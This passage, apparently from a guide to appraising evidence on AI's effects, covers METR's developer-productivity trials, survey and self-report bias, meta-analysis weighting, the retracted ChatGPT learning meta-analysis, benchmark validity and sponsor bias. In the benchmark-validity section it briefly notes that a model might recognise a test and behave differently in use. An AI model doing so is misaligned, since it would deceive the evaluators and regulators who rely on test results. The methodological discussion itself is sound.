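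ROBINS-I is the counterpart for non-randomised studies. Its developers launched a second version in November 2024 and were still revising the draft a year later. According to Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I tool to assess risk of bias* (2025), it adds algorithms that suggest a rating from the reviewers' answers, and it covers immortal time bias, which the 2016 version omitted. Usage data on AI are prone to this bias. For example, a company might count only pupils who completed ten lessons as users of its AI tutor and compare them with everybody else. Any pupil who gave up in the third week would then be in the comparison group, so the users would look better even if the tutor had no effect.

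*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) covers studies in which researchers build or test a model that makes predictions about patients, such as who will develop sepsis. Reviewers use it to assess the model's development and evaluation separately. A good rating means that the published accuracy is believable, but it does not show that patients benefit.

### METR's 2025 trial of coding assistants

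Most trials of coding assistants before 2025 found benefits, but often on artificial tasks or with outcomes that AI can inflate. Field experiments reported increases of 14 to 51% in lines of code, code submissions and similar counts. An assistant that writes wordier code raises the number of lines without getting more work done.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial designed to avoid both problems. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers, paid them $150 an hour, and had them work on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed.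 Because the developers defined the tasks before the flip, AI could not change what counted as a task.

The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported the time they spent on each task, including corrections after another developer had reviewed the work.

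To estimate the effect, the researchers fitted this equation:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use it and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Including F adjusts for how hard the task looked beforehand. The percentage change due to AI is e^β − 1, which came to 19% more time, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% more. The raw averages differed by 34%, partly because harder tasks happened to be assigned to the AI group, so the adjustment reduced the estimated slowdown.

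The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The measured time was 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a saving of 39%, and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers' over-optimism about AI, their deep familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of the maintainers' unwritten knowledge. The study had too few tasks to test these explanations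 properly, and the researchers call this part of the analysis speculative.

The researchers also warn against applying the 19% to unfamiliar code, small new projects or later models. The trial is evidence about early-2025 tools used by people who had the least to gain from them.

### The follow-up and what came after

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR was more concerned about the developers and tasks missing from the trial.

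More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The pay had also fallen, to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks they would not want to do without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. METR concludes that the estimates probably understate the benefit and are only very weak evidence of its size.

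Judged by the five domains of RoB 2, the two trials compare as follows.

| Domain | 2025 trial (Becker and colleagues) | Follow-up (METR) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | Low risk. A coin flip followed the listing and forecasting of tasks. A different random scheme for 25 early tasks made no difference. | Low risk. Developers again submitted tasks before randomisation. |
| Deviations from intended interventions | Some concerns. Nobody was blinded, and several developers said the study led them to overuse AI. They used it in 3 of 54 recorded tasks where it was forbidden. | Some concerns. Nobody was blinded, and some developers said that the quality of their finished work differed with AI. |
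| Missing outcome data | Some concerns. Developers failed to finish 7 tasks without AI and 6 with it, and dropped 24 more on purpose. Those who left none unfinished by accident were slowed by 21%. | High risk. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the condition without AI. One finished none of them. |
| Measurement of the outcome | Low risk. Developers timed themselves, but recordings of the same tasks gave nearly the same slowdown, 25% against 24%. | Some concerns. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent ran found it hard to report their time. |
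| Selection of the reported result | Low risk for the direction. Other estimators and outcome measures also showed a slowdown, though its size varied. | Low risk. METR released the data and reported both groups along with its doubts. |
| Overall | Some concerns | High risk |

The problem METR considers most serious, that developers held back some tasks before random assignment, is hard to find in the table. Holding tasks back changes which tasks the result applies to, which GRADE reviewers would call indirectness, but it does not bias the comparison among the tasks that remain. A reader who looked only at risk of bias would miss this problem, and would also miss the developers who never signed up.

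METR believes the missing tasks would have shown a larger benefit, based on the developers' own guesses about where AI helps. Developers in the 2025 trial were too optimistic overall, but their guesses were still informative about how tasks compared, since AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. METR is therefore probably right about the direction of the error, but its size is unknown.

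METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids most of these difficulties. The researchers gave every participant the same task, speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model, and randomly assigned them to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not pick their tasks, and none had to give up AI. But the pilot compares a newer model with an older one on a single task, so it can't show how either compares with working without AI. METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its papers.

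METR has also looked for a speed-up without running a trial. For an assessment published in November 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data, staff surveys and interviews at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that they estimated the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, or between 1.1 and 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The 80% figure is less certain because they couldn't compare Anthropic with a version of itself working without AI. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

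### When to take people's word

People are the best source on their own pain, distress and satisfaction. An observer can count how often a patient winces, but the count doesn't disprove the patient's report that the pain has gone. The same holds for some effects of AI. In the 2025 trial, several developers found work with AI less effortful, and 69% of participants kept using Cursor afterwards. Their own reports are the best evidence about effort, and less effort may be a good reason to use a tool that saves no time.

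Speed and learning, by contrast, can be measured with a clock or a test, so self-reports of them are a substitute for something better. How good a substitute depends on what people have to report. In the 2025 trial, recordings confirmed the developers' reports of how long tasks had taken. Their forecasts also tracked the actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6. But they misjudged how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, which nobody had observed.

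People can misreport simple facts too. After the paper appeared, one developer corrected an earlier answer, telling the researchers about having used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. Only one other developer had more than 50 hours. With both included, the estimated speed-up for experienced users fell from about 25% to roughly zero.

Surveys about AI and productivity usually depend on a comparison that people find hard to make. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent said they worked 3 times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Two of the wordings produced different answers, although METR had intended them to be equivalent.

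The gap between speed and value plausibly arises because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise skip. Someone who uses AI to build an elaborate chart in ten minutes has saved a day compared with building it by hand, but the chart hardly advances the project.

METR also checked for exaggeration. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of 10 times or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been better calibrated or may have given that result too much weight. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be over-represented.

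Surveys are still useful. They are inexpensive, they reach people whom no trial will recruit, and if repeated with the same wording, they may reveal a trend even if every answer is too high. But that bias matters when a decision depends on the level rather than the trend. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) found that a survey of the company's staff about their use of its model provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

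Students' own reports of how much they learned can also be wrong, because effort can feel like failure. Louis Deslauriers and co-authors (2019) compared lectures with active problem-solving in university physics classes. The students who had solved problems scored higher on a test of the material, yet felt that they had learned less. With an AI tutor that makes the work feel easy, students could learn less but feel that they had learned more, and a satisfaction survey would record this as success.

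### Questionnaires and expectations

Where self-report is the right measure, its quality still depends on how researchers collect it. A validated instrument is a fixed set of questions that earlier studies have checked, for instance by comparing the answers with a clinician's diagnosis. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, has nine questions about the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3. A score of 12 therefore means much the same in one study as in another, unlike a score on a question that an AI company wrote for its own user survey.

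Validating a questionnaire doesn't remove the effect of expectations on people's answers. In 2025, Michael Heinz and co-authors published a trial in *NEJM AI* of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. The 210 participants were adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, who either used Therabot for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Among those with depression, questionnaire scores fell by an average of 6.13 points with the chatbot and 2.63 on the waiting list, a large difference of about 0.85 standard deviations.

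It was right to measure distress and to have participants report it themselves, but they knew whether they had received the treatment. People who have spent hours with a new therapy may hope that it worked and answer accordingly, while people on a waiting list may feel let down or delay seeking other help. The comparison would have been fairer if the control group had used a different app of similar appeal, such as a friendly chatbot with no training in therapy. Both groups would then have had attention and some reason for hope.

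Researchers disagree about how much of such an effect is due to expectations. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and co-authors (2014) collected 12 trials that randomly assigned patients to either a blinded or an unblinded comparison. On average, the effects patients reported were 0.56 standard deviations larger when they knew their treatment. However, most of those trials tested acupuncture, for which patients' hopes may be unusually high. Helene Moustgaard and co-authors (2020) compared blinded with unblinded trials across 142 meta-analyses and found no clear average difference, even for patient-reported outcomes, although their estimates were imprecise.

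Reviewers therefore can't just subtract half a standard deviation from the Therabot result. They can rate it at high risk of measurement bias and check which result the expectations favoured, as the reviewers of the primaquine trials did. Expectations probably favoured the chatbot in the Therabot trial. They also favoured AI in METR's 2025 trial, but the measured result went the other way, so those expectations don't explain it.

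### Tests that the researchers wrote

An objective test can also bias a result if the people who designed the intervention wrote the test. Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin (2016) examined 645 evaluations of educational programmes. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations on tests made by the researchers and 0.20 on independent ones.

The most likely reason is that the test overlaps with the teaching material. Suppose an AI tutor teaches fractions with a particular kind of diagram, and its makers write a test full of those diagrams. The control group has also learned fractions, but sees the diagrams for the first time in the test. If students were assigned at random, nobody dropped out and a computer marked the tests, reviewers using RoB 2 might find little to fault. The What Works Clearinghouse has a rule against tests that are too closely aligned with the programme, but a test can pass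 it and still favour the programme's own material.

Researchers can fairly reply that a general mathematics test may include only two questions on fractions, and so miss a real improvement in the one thing the tutor taught. This may explain some of the difference that Cheung and Slavin found. They also compared different studies, and those that used researchers' own tests may have differed in other ways. Still, a parent who hears that a tutor raises attainment expects improvement beyond questions that use the tutor's own diagrams. If the average ratio held for an AI tutor, a gain of 0.25 on its makers' test would correspond to about 0.12 on an independent one. A trial could settle the matter for that tutor by adding one more test and reporting both results.

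## Pooling studies and carrying results over to new models and settings

After judging the studies one by one, reviewers can pool the results, and the pooled number depends heavily on how much weight each study gets. Suppose a small study of an AI tutor finds an effect of 1.2 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.4, and a large study finds 0.1, with a standard error of 0.1. The plain average is 0.65, about three times the effect Cheung and Slavin found for educational programmes on independent tests. Weighting each study by its precision, the inverse of its squared standard error, gives the small study a weight of 1 / 0.4² = 6.25 and the large one a weight of 1 / 0.1² = 100. The weighted average is (6.25 × 1.2 + 100 × 0.1) / 106.25, or about 0.16.

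That calculation assumes that both studies estimate the same true effect. The assumption is doubtful here, because if it were true, results this far apart would occur less than 1% of the time. Many reviewers would instead use a random-effects model, in which the true effect varies from study to study and the pooled figure estimates the average. They estimate the variance of the true effects, called τ² (tau squared), and add it to each study's squared standard error before calculating the weights. In the example, a common formula gives a τ² of about 0.52. The weights become 1 / (0.16 + 0.52) = 1.5 and 1 / (0.01 + 0.52) = 1.9, and the pooled effect rises to 0.58.

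Two studies are too few to estimate τ² properly, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree in real meta-analyses. When results disagree, the random-effects model gives small studies more influence. That is reasonable if the small studies found larger effects because they tested, say, younger pupils. But the pooled estimate is too high if the reason is that researchers never published the small studies that found little effect.

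### Results that disagree

Effects can vary widely around a pooled average, as research on coding assistants shows. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 16 estimates from 14 studies and found that the assistants raised programmers' productivity by 0.33 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. But I² was 99%, so almost none of the variation between estimates was due to chance, and the estimated variance of the true effects (τ²) was 0.22. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −0.6 and 1.25. The confidence interval describes only the average effect, while a company deciding whether to buy an assistant needs to know where in the wider range its own programmers would fall.

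The researchers tested six possible explanations for the spread, and only the setting of the study clearly mattered. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither of the last two differed significantly from zero. Laboratory tasks are usually short and self-contained, while real projects involve old code, colleagues and quality checks. Setting explained only about 36% of the variation, and there were just three company studies and four open-source ones. Even so, 0.19 is a better starting estimate for programmers in companies than 0.33, though it is very uncertain.

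The risk-of-bias ratings might also change the headline figure. Studies at lower risk of bias had an average effect of 0.08 and those at higher risk 0.50, although a gap of that size could be due to chance. Under the Core GRADE rule, reviewers would report the 0.08 if they judged that the two groups differed and that the lower-risk studies carried enough weight. They might also object to mixing outcomes. Nine of the studies measured the time taken, four counted commits (saved changes to the code) and one counted lines of code, which AI can inflate.

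### The retracted meta-analysis of ChatGPT

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis of ChatGPT's effects on student learning in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*. They covered 51 studies published between November 2022 and February 2025 and reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 81st percentile. They reported smaller gains in students' perceptions of learning (0.456) and in higher-order thinking (0.457), and they recommended using ChatGPT widely across grade levels.

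Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh, told 404 Media that people had opened the paper almost 400,000 times within a month (*'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, 2026). Other researchers cited it more than 500 times, including 262 times in Springer Nature's peer-reviewed journals, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

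Six days after publication, Bartoš, Martinková and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* and reached the conclusion in their title. Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, of the Arctic University of Norway, spent two weeks corresponding with Wang and Fan about errors. When this did not resolve the problems, they called for editorial action, including retraction, in *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*. They reported many mistakes in copying data from the original studies, as well as inconsistent reporting and faults in the analysis.

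Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* reports that Ingebrigtsen and Lukic found that Wang and Fan's paper gave inconsistent counts of the included studies, mislabeled several of them, and did not weight them properly. Judging by the paper's forest plot, a chart that shows each study's result beside the pooled one, the effect on learning performance should have been nearer 0.5 than 0.867. Some of the studies were also very small or had implausibly large effects, and such studies distort an average most when the weights are wrong.

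Springer Nature retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. In the notice, which 404 Media quotes, the editor cites "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that "undermine the confidence the Editor can place in the validity of the analysis". The authors had not replied to correspondence about the retraction. The editor does not list the discrepancies, so readers have to turn to the critics to learn what was wrong. The editor also gives no corrected figure, accuses no one of misconduct and does not conclude that ChatGPT fails to help students. The retraction removes one argument that ChatGPT helps them, but the 51 studies still have to be judged on their merits.

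### The studies underneath

Four of the 51 should not have been included. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) found that one was a duplicate, one had itself been retracted, one did not compare an experimental group with a control group, and one was a meta-analysis. The paper also excluded two in which students never used ChatGPT themselves. That left 46 comparisons between a group with ChatGPT and a group without it.

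Lawson and colleagues checked whether the two groups in each comparison had the same kind of teaching, the same practice for the final test and the same amount of time. They could confirm all three in only 3 of the 46 comparisons, mainly because information was missing. When they counted unclear cases as matching, 29 passed. In the other 17, the teaching methods definitely differed, and in 16 of those the difference favoured the ChatGPT group. For instance, students with ChatGPT might get feedback on their work while the control group got none.

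In eight of the 46 comparisons, students in the ChatGPT group could still use it during the final test. Only 28 comparisons measured learning directly and without such help. The ChatGPT group did better in 18 of these, but Lawson and colleagues could confirm for only 2 of the 18 that the groups had been treated alike.

If a school's pupils currently get no feedback and ChatGPT would give them some, comparing ChatGPT with no feedback is the right test of whether to adopt it, even though the two groups aren't taught identically. But the comparison doesn't support a claim about ChatGPT in particular, since a printed answer sheet with explanations might have done as well.

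Other meta-analyses have problems like those in Wang and Fan's. An earlier one by Deng and co-authors pooled 62 studies and reported an effect of 0.70, and its wider review includes 31 of Wang and Fan's studies. Weidlich, Gašević and Drachsler (2025), in *ChatGPT in education. An effect in search of a cause*, audited some of the studies Deng had pooled. They checked for a precise description of what students did with ChatGPT, a description of what the control group did, and a valid test of learning. Only a small minority of the studies had all three. In 2026 Patrick O'Neill examined 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses of AI in education and reported serious faults in every one, according to Williamson's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, published in Code Acts in Education.

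### What a GRADE review would have caught

Some of these faults are among GRADE's five reasons for rating down. Publication bias is one, and the reanalysis by Bartoš and colleagues would have given reviewers grounds to lower the rating. Inconsistency is probably another, since Wang and Fan combined different subjects, age groups and uses of ChatGPT. Reviewers probably would not have lowered the rating for imprecision, because pooling dozens of studies tends to produce a narrow interval even when the studies are poor.

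The unequal teaching is harder to classify. Suppose researchers randomly assign students to ChatGPT with feedback or to no feedback, no students drop out, and the tests are marked blind. Reviewers using RoB 2 could rate the result at low risk of bias, because it is a sound estimate of the difference between those two conditions. They would find the fault only when they compared those conditions with the PICO question. If the question is whether ChatGPT teaches better than a teacher who also gives feedback, the study has the wrong comparison, and reviewers should rate the evidence down for indirectness. They should do the same for tests that students took with ChatGPT open, because those tests do not measure what the students had learned.

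The remaining errors, such as the miscopied data, the duplicate, the wrong weights and the meta-analysis counted as a study, are faults in the review. GRADE has no domain for them because its five domains concern the studies that a review covers. Reviewers who did not check the pooled figure could rate it "very low certainty" for good reasons and still repeat 0.867 when the paper's own chart indicated 0.5.

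Separate checklists exist for assessing systematic reviews. One of them, AMSTAR 2, covers whether two people independently selected the studies and extracted the data. Two people can still agree on a wrong number, so someone has to go back to the original papers and redo the calculations.

*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching, includes some of that checking. Two team members code each study. The whole team examines any study that has implausible statistics or cites papers that do not exist, and excludes it if the original researchers do not answer questions about it. The team publishes a new version every two months, which lets them correct mistakes. In the sixth version, from November 2026, they added five studies and removed two, and the pooled effect fell from 0.57 to 0.52. The new estimate is based on 37 studies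 with 6,061 participants.

A corrected average can still be too optimistic if the published studies are a biased selection. Bartoš and co-authors combined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*. Adjusting for publication bias cut the average effect to 0.196, about a third of its unadjusted size, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.323. They estimated that a new study's effect could lie anywhere from −1.521 to 1.908, which is too wide to guide a school. Strohmaier and colleagues found no evidence of publication bias in their own set of studies. Both results may be right, because the larger analysis includes many kinds of AI and many subjects, but the disagreement is a reason to be careful with the 0.52.

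### Evidence about a model that has been replaced

Even a flawless meta-analysis covers only the systems that researchers tested, and those may no longer be on sale. Core GRADE treats this as indirectness. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, distinguish it from inconsistency by the data available. If some trials used an old model and others a new one, reviewers can compare the results and treat any difference as a matter of inconsistency. If every trial used the old model, reviewers have to reason about whether the effect would carry over, which Guyatt and colleagues consider less secure.

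Their example of evidence that became outdated comes from covid-19. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that two antibody treatments, sotrovimab and a combination of casirivimab and imdevimab, reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them. The antibodies work by attaching to the virus's spike protein, which changed in the omicron variants. Laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised these variants much less well. Nobody had run trials against the new variants, but the WHO panel judged that the old trials had become very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the treatments.

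In the antibody case the disease changed while the drug stayed the same, but with AI the treatment changes, often within months of a trial, and the people and tasks may change too as users become familiar with it. The panel also knew how the drug worked, so it could use a laboratory test of the crucial step to predict which way the effect would move. Nobody has identified such a step for an AI tutor. A newer model may explain fractions better, which should help pupils, or it may give away complete answers more readily, which could harm them. Higher scores on a mathematics benchmark don't show which effect is larger.

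Continuous glucose monitors for people with diabetes are a closer match. The first ones, approved in the late 1990s, worked for a few days at a time, while later ones last for weeks or months and can control an insulin pump. Guideline panels have alternated between excluding studies of obsolete monitors and including those studies with a lower rating. Excluding them can leave a panel with almost no studies. AI systems are replaced faster, so excluding older studies would often leave none, and it is usually better to include them with a lower rating. Guyatt and colleagues note that even very low certainty evidence is better than none.

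Under Core GRADE, when trials found in a search for direct evidence differ from the review question only in such things as patients' age or other illnesses, reviewers usually don't rate down the certainty of the evidence, because treatments rarely work differently across such groups. That default rests on long experience with medical treatments and may not suit AI. Maier and colleagues found a large effect in laboratories and almost none in open-source projects, which suggests that reviewers of AI studies shouldn't make the same assumption. The laboratory and open-source studies may have differed in other ways, but until someone shows that effects usually carry over, it is safer to assume that a new setting could change them.

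People in a new setting may also use the system less. In a trial of more than 84,000 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden, an invitation to have a colonoscopy reduced the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, but many of those invited never went. An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated that the reduction would have been 45% if everyone invited had gone. The 45% estimate is more useful to a patient who intends to have the test, and the 18% figure is more useful to a health ministry planning to send out invitations. Similarly, a parent who will sit beside a child using an AI tutor needs a different estimate from an education ministry buying the same model for every school.

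The comparison can also go out of date. Guyatt and colleagues report that in 7 of 49 trials for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, the control group received an older treatment after another trial had already shown a better one. A trial comparing a new AI tutor with paper worksheets has a similar weakness if most pupils who would use the tutor already have a free chatbot.

### What survives a change of model

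Some findings about a model still hold for later models. If researchers show that a model can do a task, later models from the same developer can usually do it as well, unless the developer has blocked it. A finding that a model *cannot* do something may be out of date at the next release. Findings about people tend to last longer than either. In METR's 2025 trial, software developers misjudged how long their tasks would have taken without AI, and a better model would not obviously improve that judgment. The trial's finding that AI slowed them down by 19% is specific to the tools of early 2025.

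How people use a system may matter more than which version they have. Strohmaier and colleagues found an average effect of 0.68 when generative AI supplemented a teacher's lessons and 0.09 when it replaced the teacher. That pattern could well hold for newer models, because a teacher does things that a chatbot doesn't, such as noticing that a pupil has stopped working. But only four studies tested AI as a replacement for the teacher, and that is the use where a much better model might change the result.

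Three of the meta-analyses offer some evidence, none of it strong, on whether better models produce larger effects. In mathematics teaching, the average effect was 0.42 in studies using 2022 technology and 0.74 in those using 2025 technology, but the intervals overlap widely. Across all years, Strohmaier and colleagues calculated that the data were only 1.7 times as likely if the state of the technology mattered as if it did not. Bartoš and co-authors found no substantial difference between studies published before and after 2023. But most of the earlier studies they pooled predate chatbots built on large language models, so this compares different kinds of system as much as weaker and stronger ones.

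Maier and colleagues added the coding studies to their analysis in order of publication and found that the pooled effect stayed about the same through 2025, even though models had improved a great deal. They infer that model capability may not be the main driver of productivity. The method only weakly supports this inference, because each new estimate averages the latest studies with all the earlier ones, so a recent improvement would barely show. Later studies may also have moved to harder settings, which would hide an improvement completely.

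Better records would make it easier to tell whether newer versions of ChatGPT did better. The *Wang2025* dataset (2026), a copy of Wang and Fan's data included in the RoBMA statistics package, lists 70 effect sizes along with the subject, grade level, study length and ChatGPT's role. It has no column for the version of ChatGPT, so nobody can use it to compare versions.

Researchers could also estimate a new model's effect by combining an old trial of an earlier model with a second trial that compares the two models. Suppose the old model cut the time for a task by 10% compared with no AI, and the second trial finds that the new model takes 20% less time than the old one. The new model would then take 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the time needed without AI, a saving of 28%. Core GRADE calls this an indirect comparison, and it works only if the two trials had similar people and tasks. The second trial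 doesn't require anyone to work without AI, which many developers in METR's follow-up had refused to do. METR's later pilot, which compared two Claude models on a fixed task, could serve as the second trial if someone had tested the older model against no AI on the same task.

### Benchmark scores as surrogate outcomes

A new model usually has benchmark scores long before it has been tested in trials. Because these scores are surrogate outcomes, reviewers have to decide how far to lower the certainty of the evidence. Guyatt and colleagues give an example from kidney disease, in which disturbed calcium and phosphate levels can lead to fractures. Early trials of new treatments measured only calcium and phosphate, so reviewers interested in fractures should lower the certainty by two levels. If the trials had measured bone density, which is more closely related to fractures, one level might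 be enough.

Benchmarks also vary in how directly they measure the outcome of interest. A high score on physics questions is indirect evidence that pupils will learn physics from a model, since the model also has to explain the material and the pupil has to remember it. A test in which pupils worked with the model for an hour and then answered questions alone would give much more direct evidence. Medical researchers have good reason to be cautious about indirect evidence. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its first results in 1989, two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths.

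A Stanford HAI guide describes five types of validity that reviewers can use to find where the link between a score and a claim is weak. It applies them to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. A model's score mostly supports the modest claim that it can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The broader claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across the sciences needs more evidence, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. The score gives little support to the broadest claim, that the model has general reasoning ability.

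| Type of validity | What reviewers check | How it applies to GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the test covers all the relevant cases | A claim about general reasoning would need many kinds of reasoning, and GPQA covers three sciences |
| Criterion | Whether scores agree with an established standard | Scores could be compared with results on real graduate examinations |
| Construct | Whether the test measures the ability in question | Multiple-choice questions may miss deeper analysis |
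| External | Whether the result holds in other settings | General reasoning should also show up in logical puzzles or philosophy |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score | Readers may take a high score as proof of expertise, so the benchmark's makers should explain how to interpret it |

A model that scores well on GPQA may have general reasoning ability, but showing this would require other evidence, such as success on quite different kinds of problems.

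Of the five kinds of validity, external validity is the closest to GRADE's indirectness. A benchmark with sound questions can still lack it, for example if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently in use. Consequential validity has no counterpart among GRADE's five domains, and it matters most when a score has legal force. Stanford HAI points out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act already makes benchmark performance part of how regulators classify a model's risk. If the benchmarks don't measure what makes a model dangerous, regulators could leave a dangerous model alone or restrict a safe one.

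## Studies funded or run by the developer

Developers usually publish the first benchmark scores for a new model and pay for some of the later trials. A company can get a favourable result without falsifying anything, because it chooses the question, the comparison, the outcome and the analysis, and can decide which results to publish. Researchers have measured the effects of these choices better in medicine than in AI, partly because drug regulators hold records of trials that companies never published.

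### How a sponsor can shape the evidence

A company that sells an AI tutor has more reason to pay for a study of pupils' marks than for a study of whether pupils stop attempting problems on their own. Each study it funds may be sound, but reviewers who gather them all will find plenty of evidence about marks and almost none about dependence on the tutor.

A sponsor can influence results more directly by choosing the comparison. Stephan Heres and co-authors (2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the trials sponsored by a drug company, the overall result favoured the sponsor's own drug, although the drugs can't all be better than each other. A company can bias such a trial by giving the rival drug at a poor dose. An AI developer can do much the same by tuning prompts for its own model for weeks and running a competitor's model at the default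 settings.

Researchers can change which outcomes they report after the data come in. In the 1990s the company now called GSK ran a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, known as Study 329. The protocol named eight outcomes, and the drug beat the placebo on none of them. The researchers tested at least 19 others, found a benefit on four, and in 2001 published an article that called the drug effective. Jon Jureidini and co-authors (2008) reconstructed this from company documents that emerged in a lawsuit.

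Even with the outcome fixed, the analyst can choose how to report it. Suppose a coding model solves each problem of a certain kind on 30% of its attempts. If it gets ten independent attempts at each problem and one success is enough, it will solve about 97% of them (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees the 97% without the number of attempts will overestimate the model's reliability.

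A company can also choose not to publish a study. Erick Turner and co-authors (2008) compared 74 antidepressant trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration with the published versions. Most of the unfavourable trials were either unpublished or published with a positive conclusion. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials appeared positive, although the agency had judged only about half of the 74 positive. The average effect was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the agency's files.

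Reboxetine, another antidepressant, is a worse case. Reviewers obtained unpublished data from its manufacturer and found that the published trials had overstated its benefit by as much as 115% compared with a placebo, and by 23% compared with the most common class of antidepressants. Guyatt and colleagues also cite a random sample of 400 trials from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, 118 of which had no public results four years after completion. At any given time, the commercially funded trials were about half as likely as the others to be published.

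One missing trial can change a conclusion. The two hypothetical tutor trials had a pooled gain of 2.6 marks, with an interval from 0.1 to 5.1. Suppose the tutor's maker had paid for both and withheld a third trial, also with 800 pupils, in which the tutor group scored 1 mark lower than the control group. With all three, the pooled gain is (5 + 4 × 2 − 4 × 1) / 9 = 1 mark, with an interval from −0.8 to 2.8. Reviewers who saw only the two published trials could be highly certain of a benefit that the full evidence doesn't establish.

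### How much sponsorship matters

A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and co-authors combined 75 papers on the sponsorship of drug and medical device studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the independent studies were favourable, about 64% of the sponsored ones would be. The sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable conclusion, and their conclusions matched their own results less often.

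Lundh and co-authors did not find that the sponsored studies did worse on the standard checks of random assignment and missing data, and they found that those studies did better on blinding. So the more favourable results mostly did not come from the kind of fault that a risk-of-bias checklist detects. Some of the difference may not be bias at all, because companies have good reason to fund trials of drugs they already expect to work.

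Education has a similar pattern. Rebecca Wolf and co-authors (2020) used data from the What Works Clearinghouse to compare evaluations that developers had carried out or commissioned with evaluations by independent researchers. The average effect was about 70% larger in the developers' studies. They also found evidence that this wasn't simply because developers who commission studies have better programmes. One co-author, Robert Slavin, had helped create a widely used reading programme, so the finding didn't serve his interests.

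If the same ratio held for AI tutors, a gain of 0.25 standard deviations in a developer's study would correspond to about 0.15 in an independent one. Applying both this discount and the one for tests that researchers wrote themselves would partly correct for the same bias twice if developers are more likely to use such tests, which they probably are.

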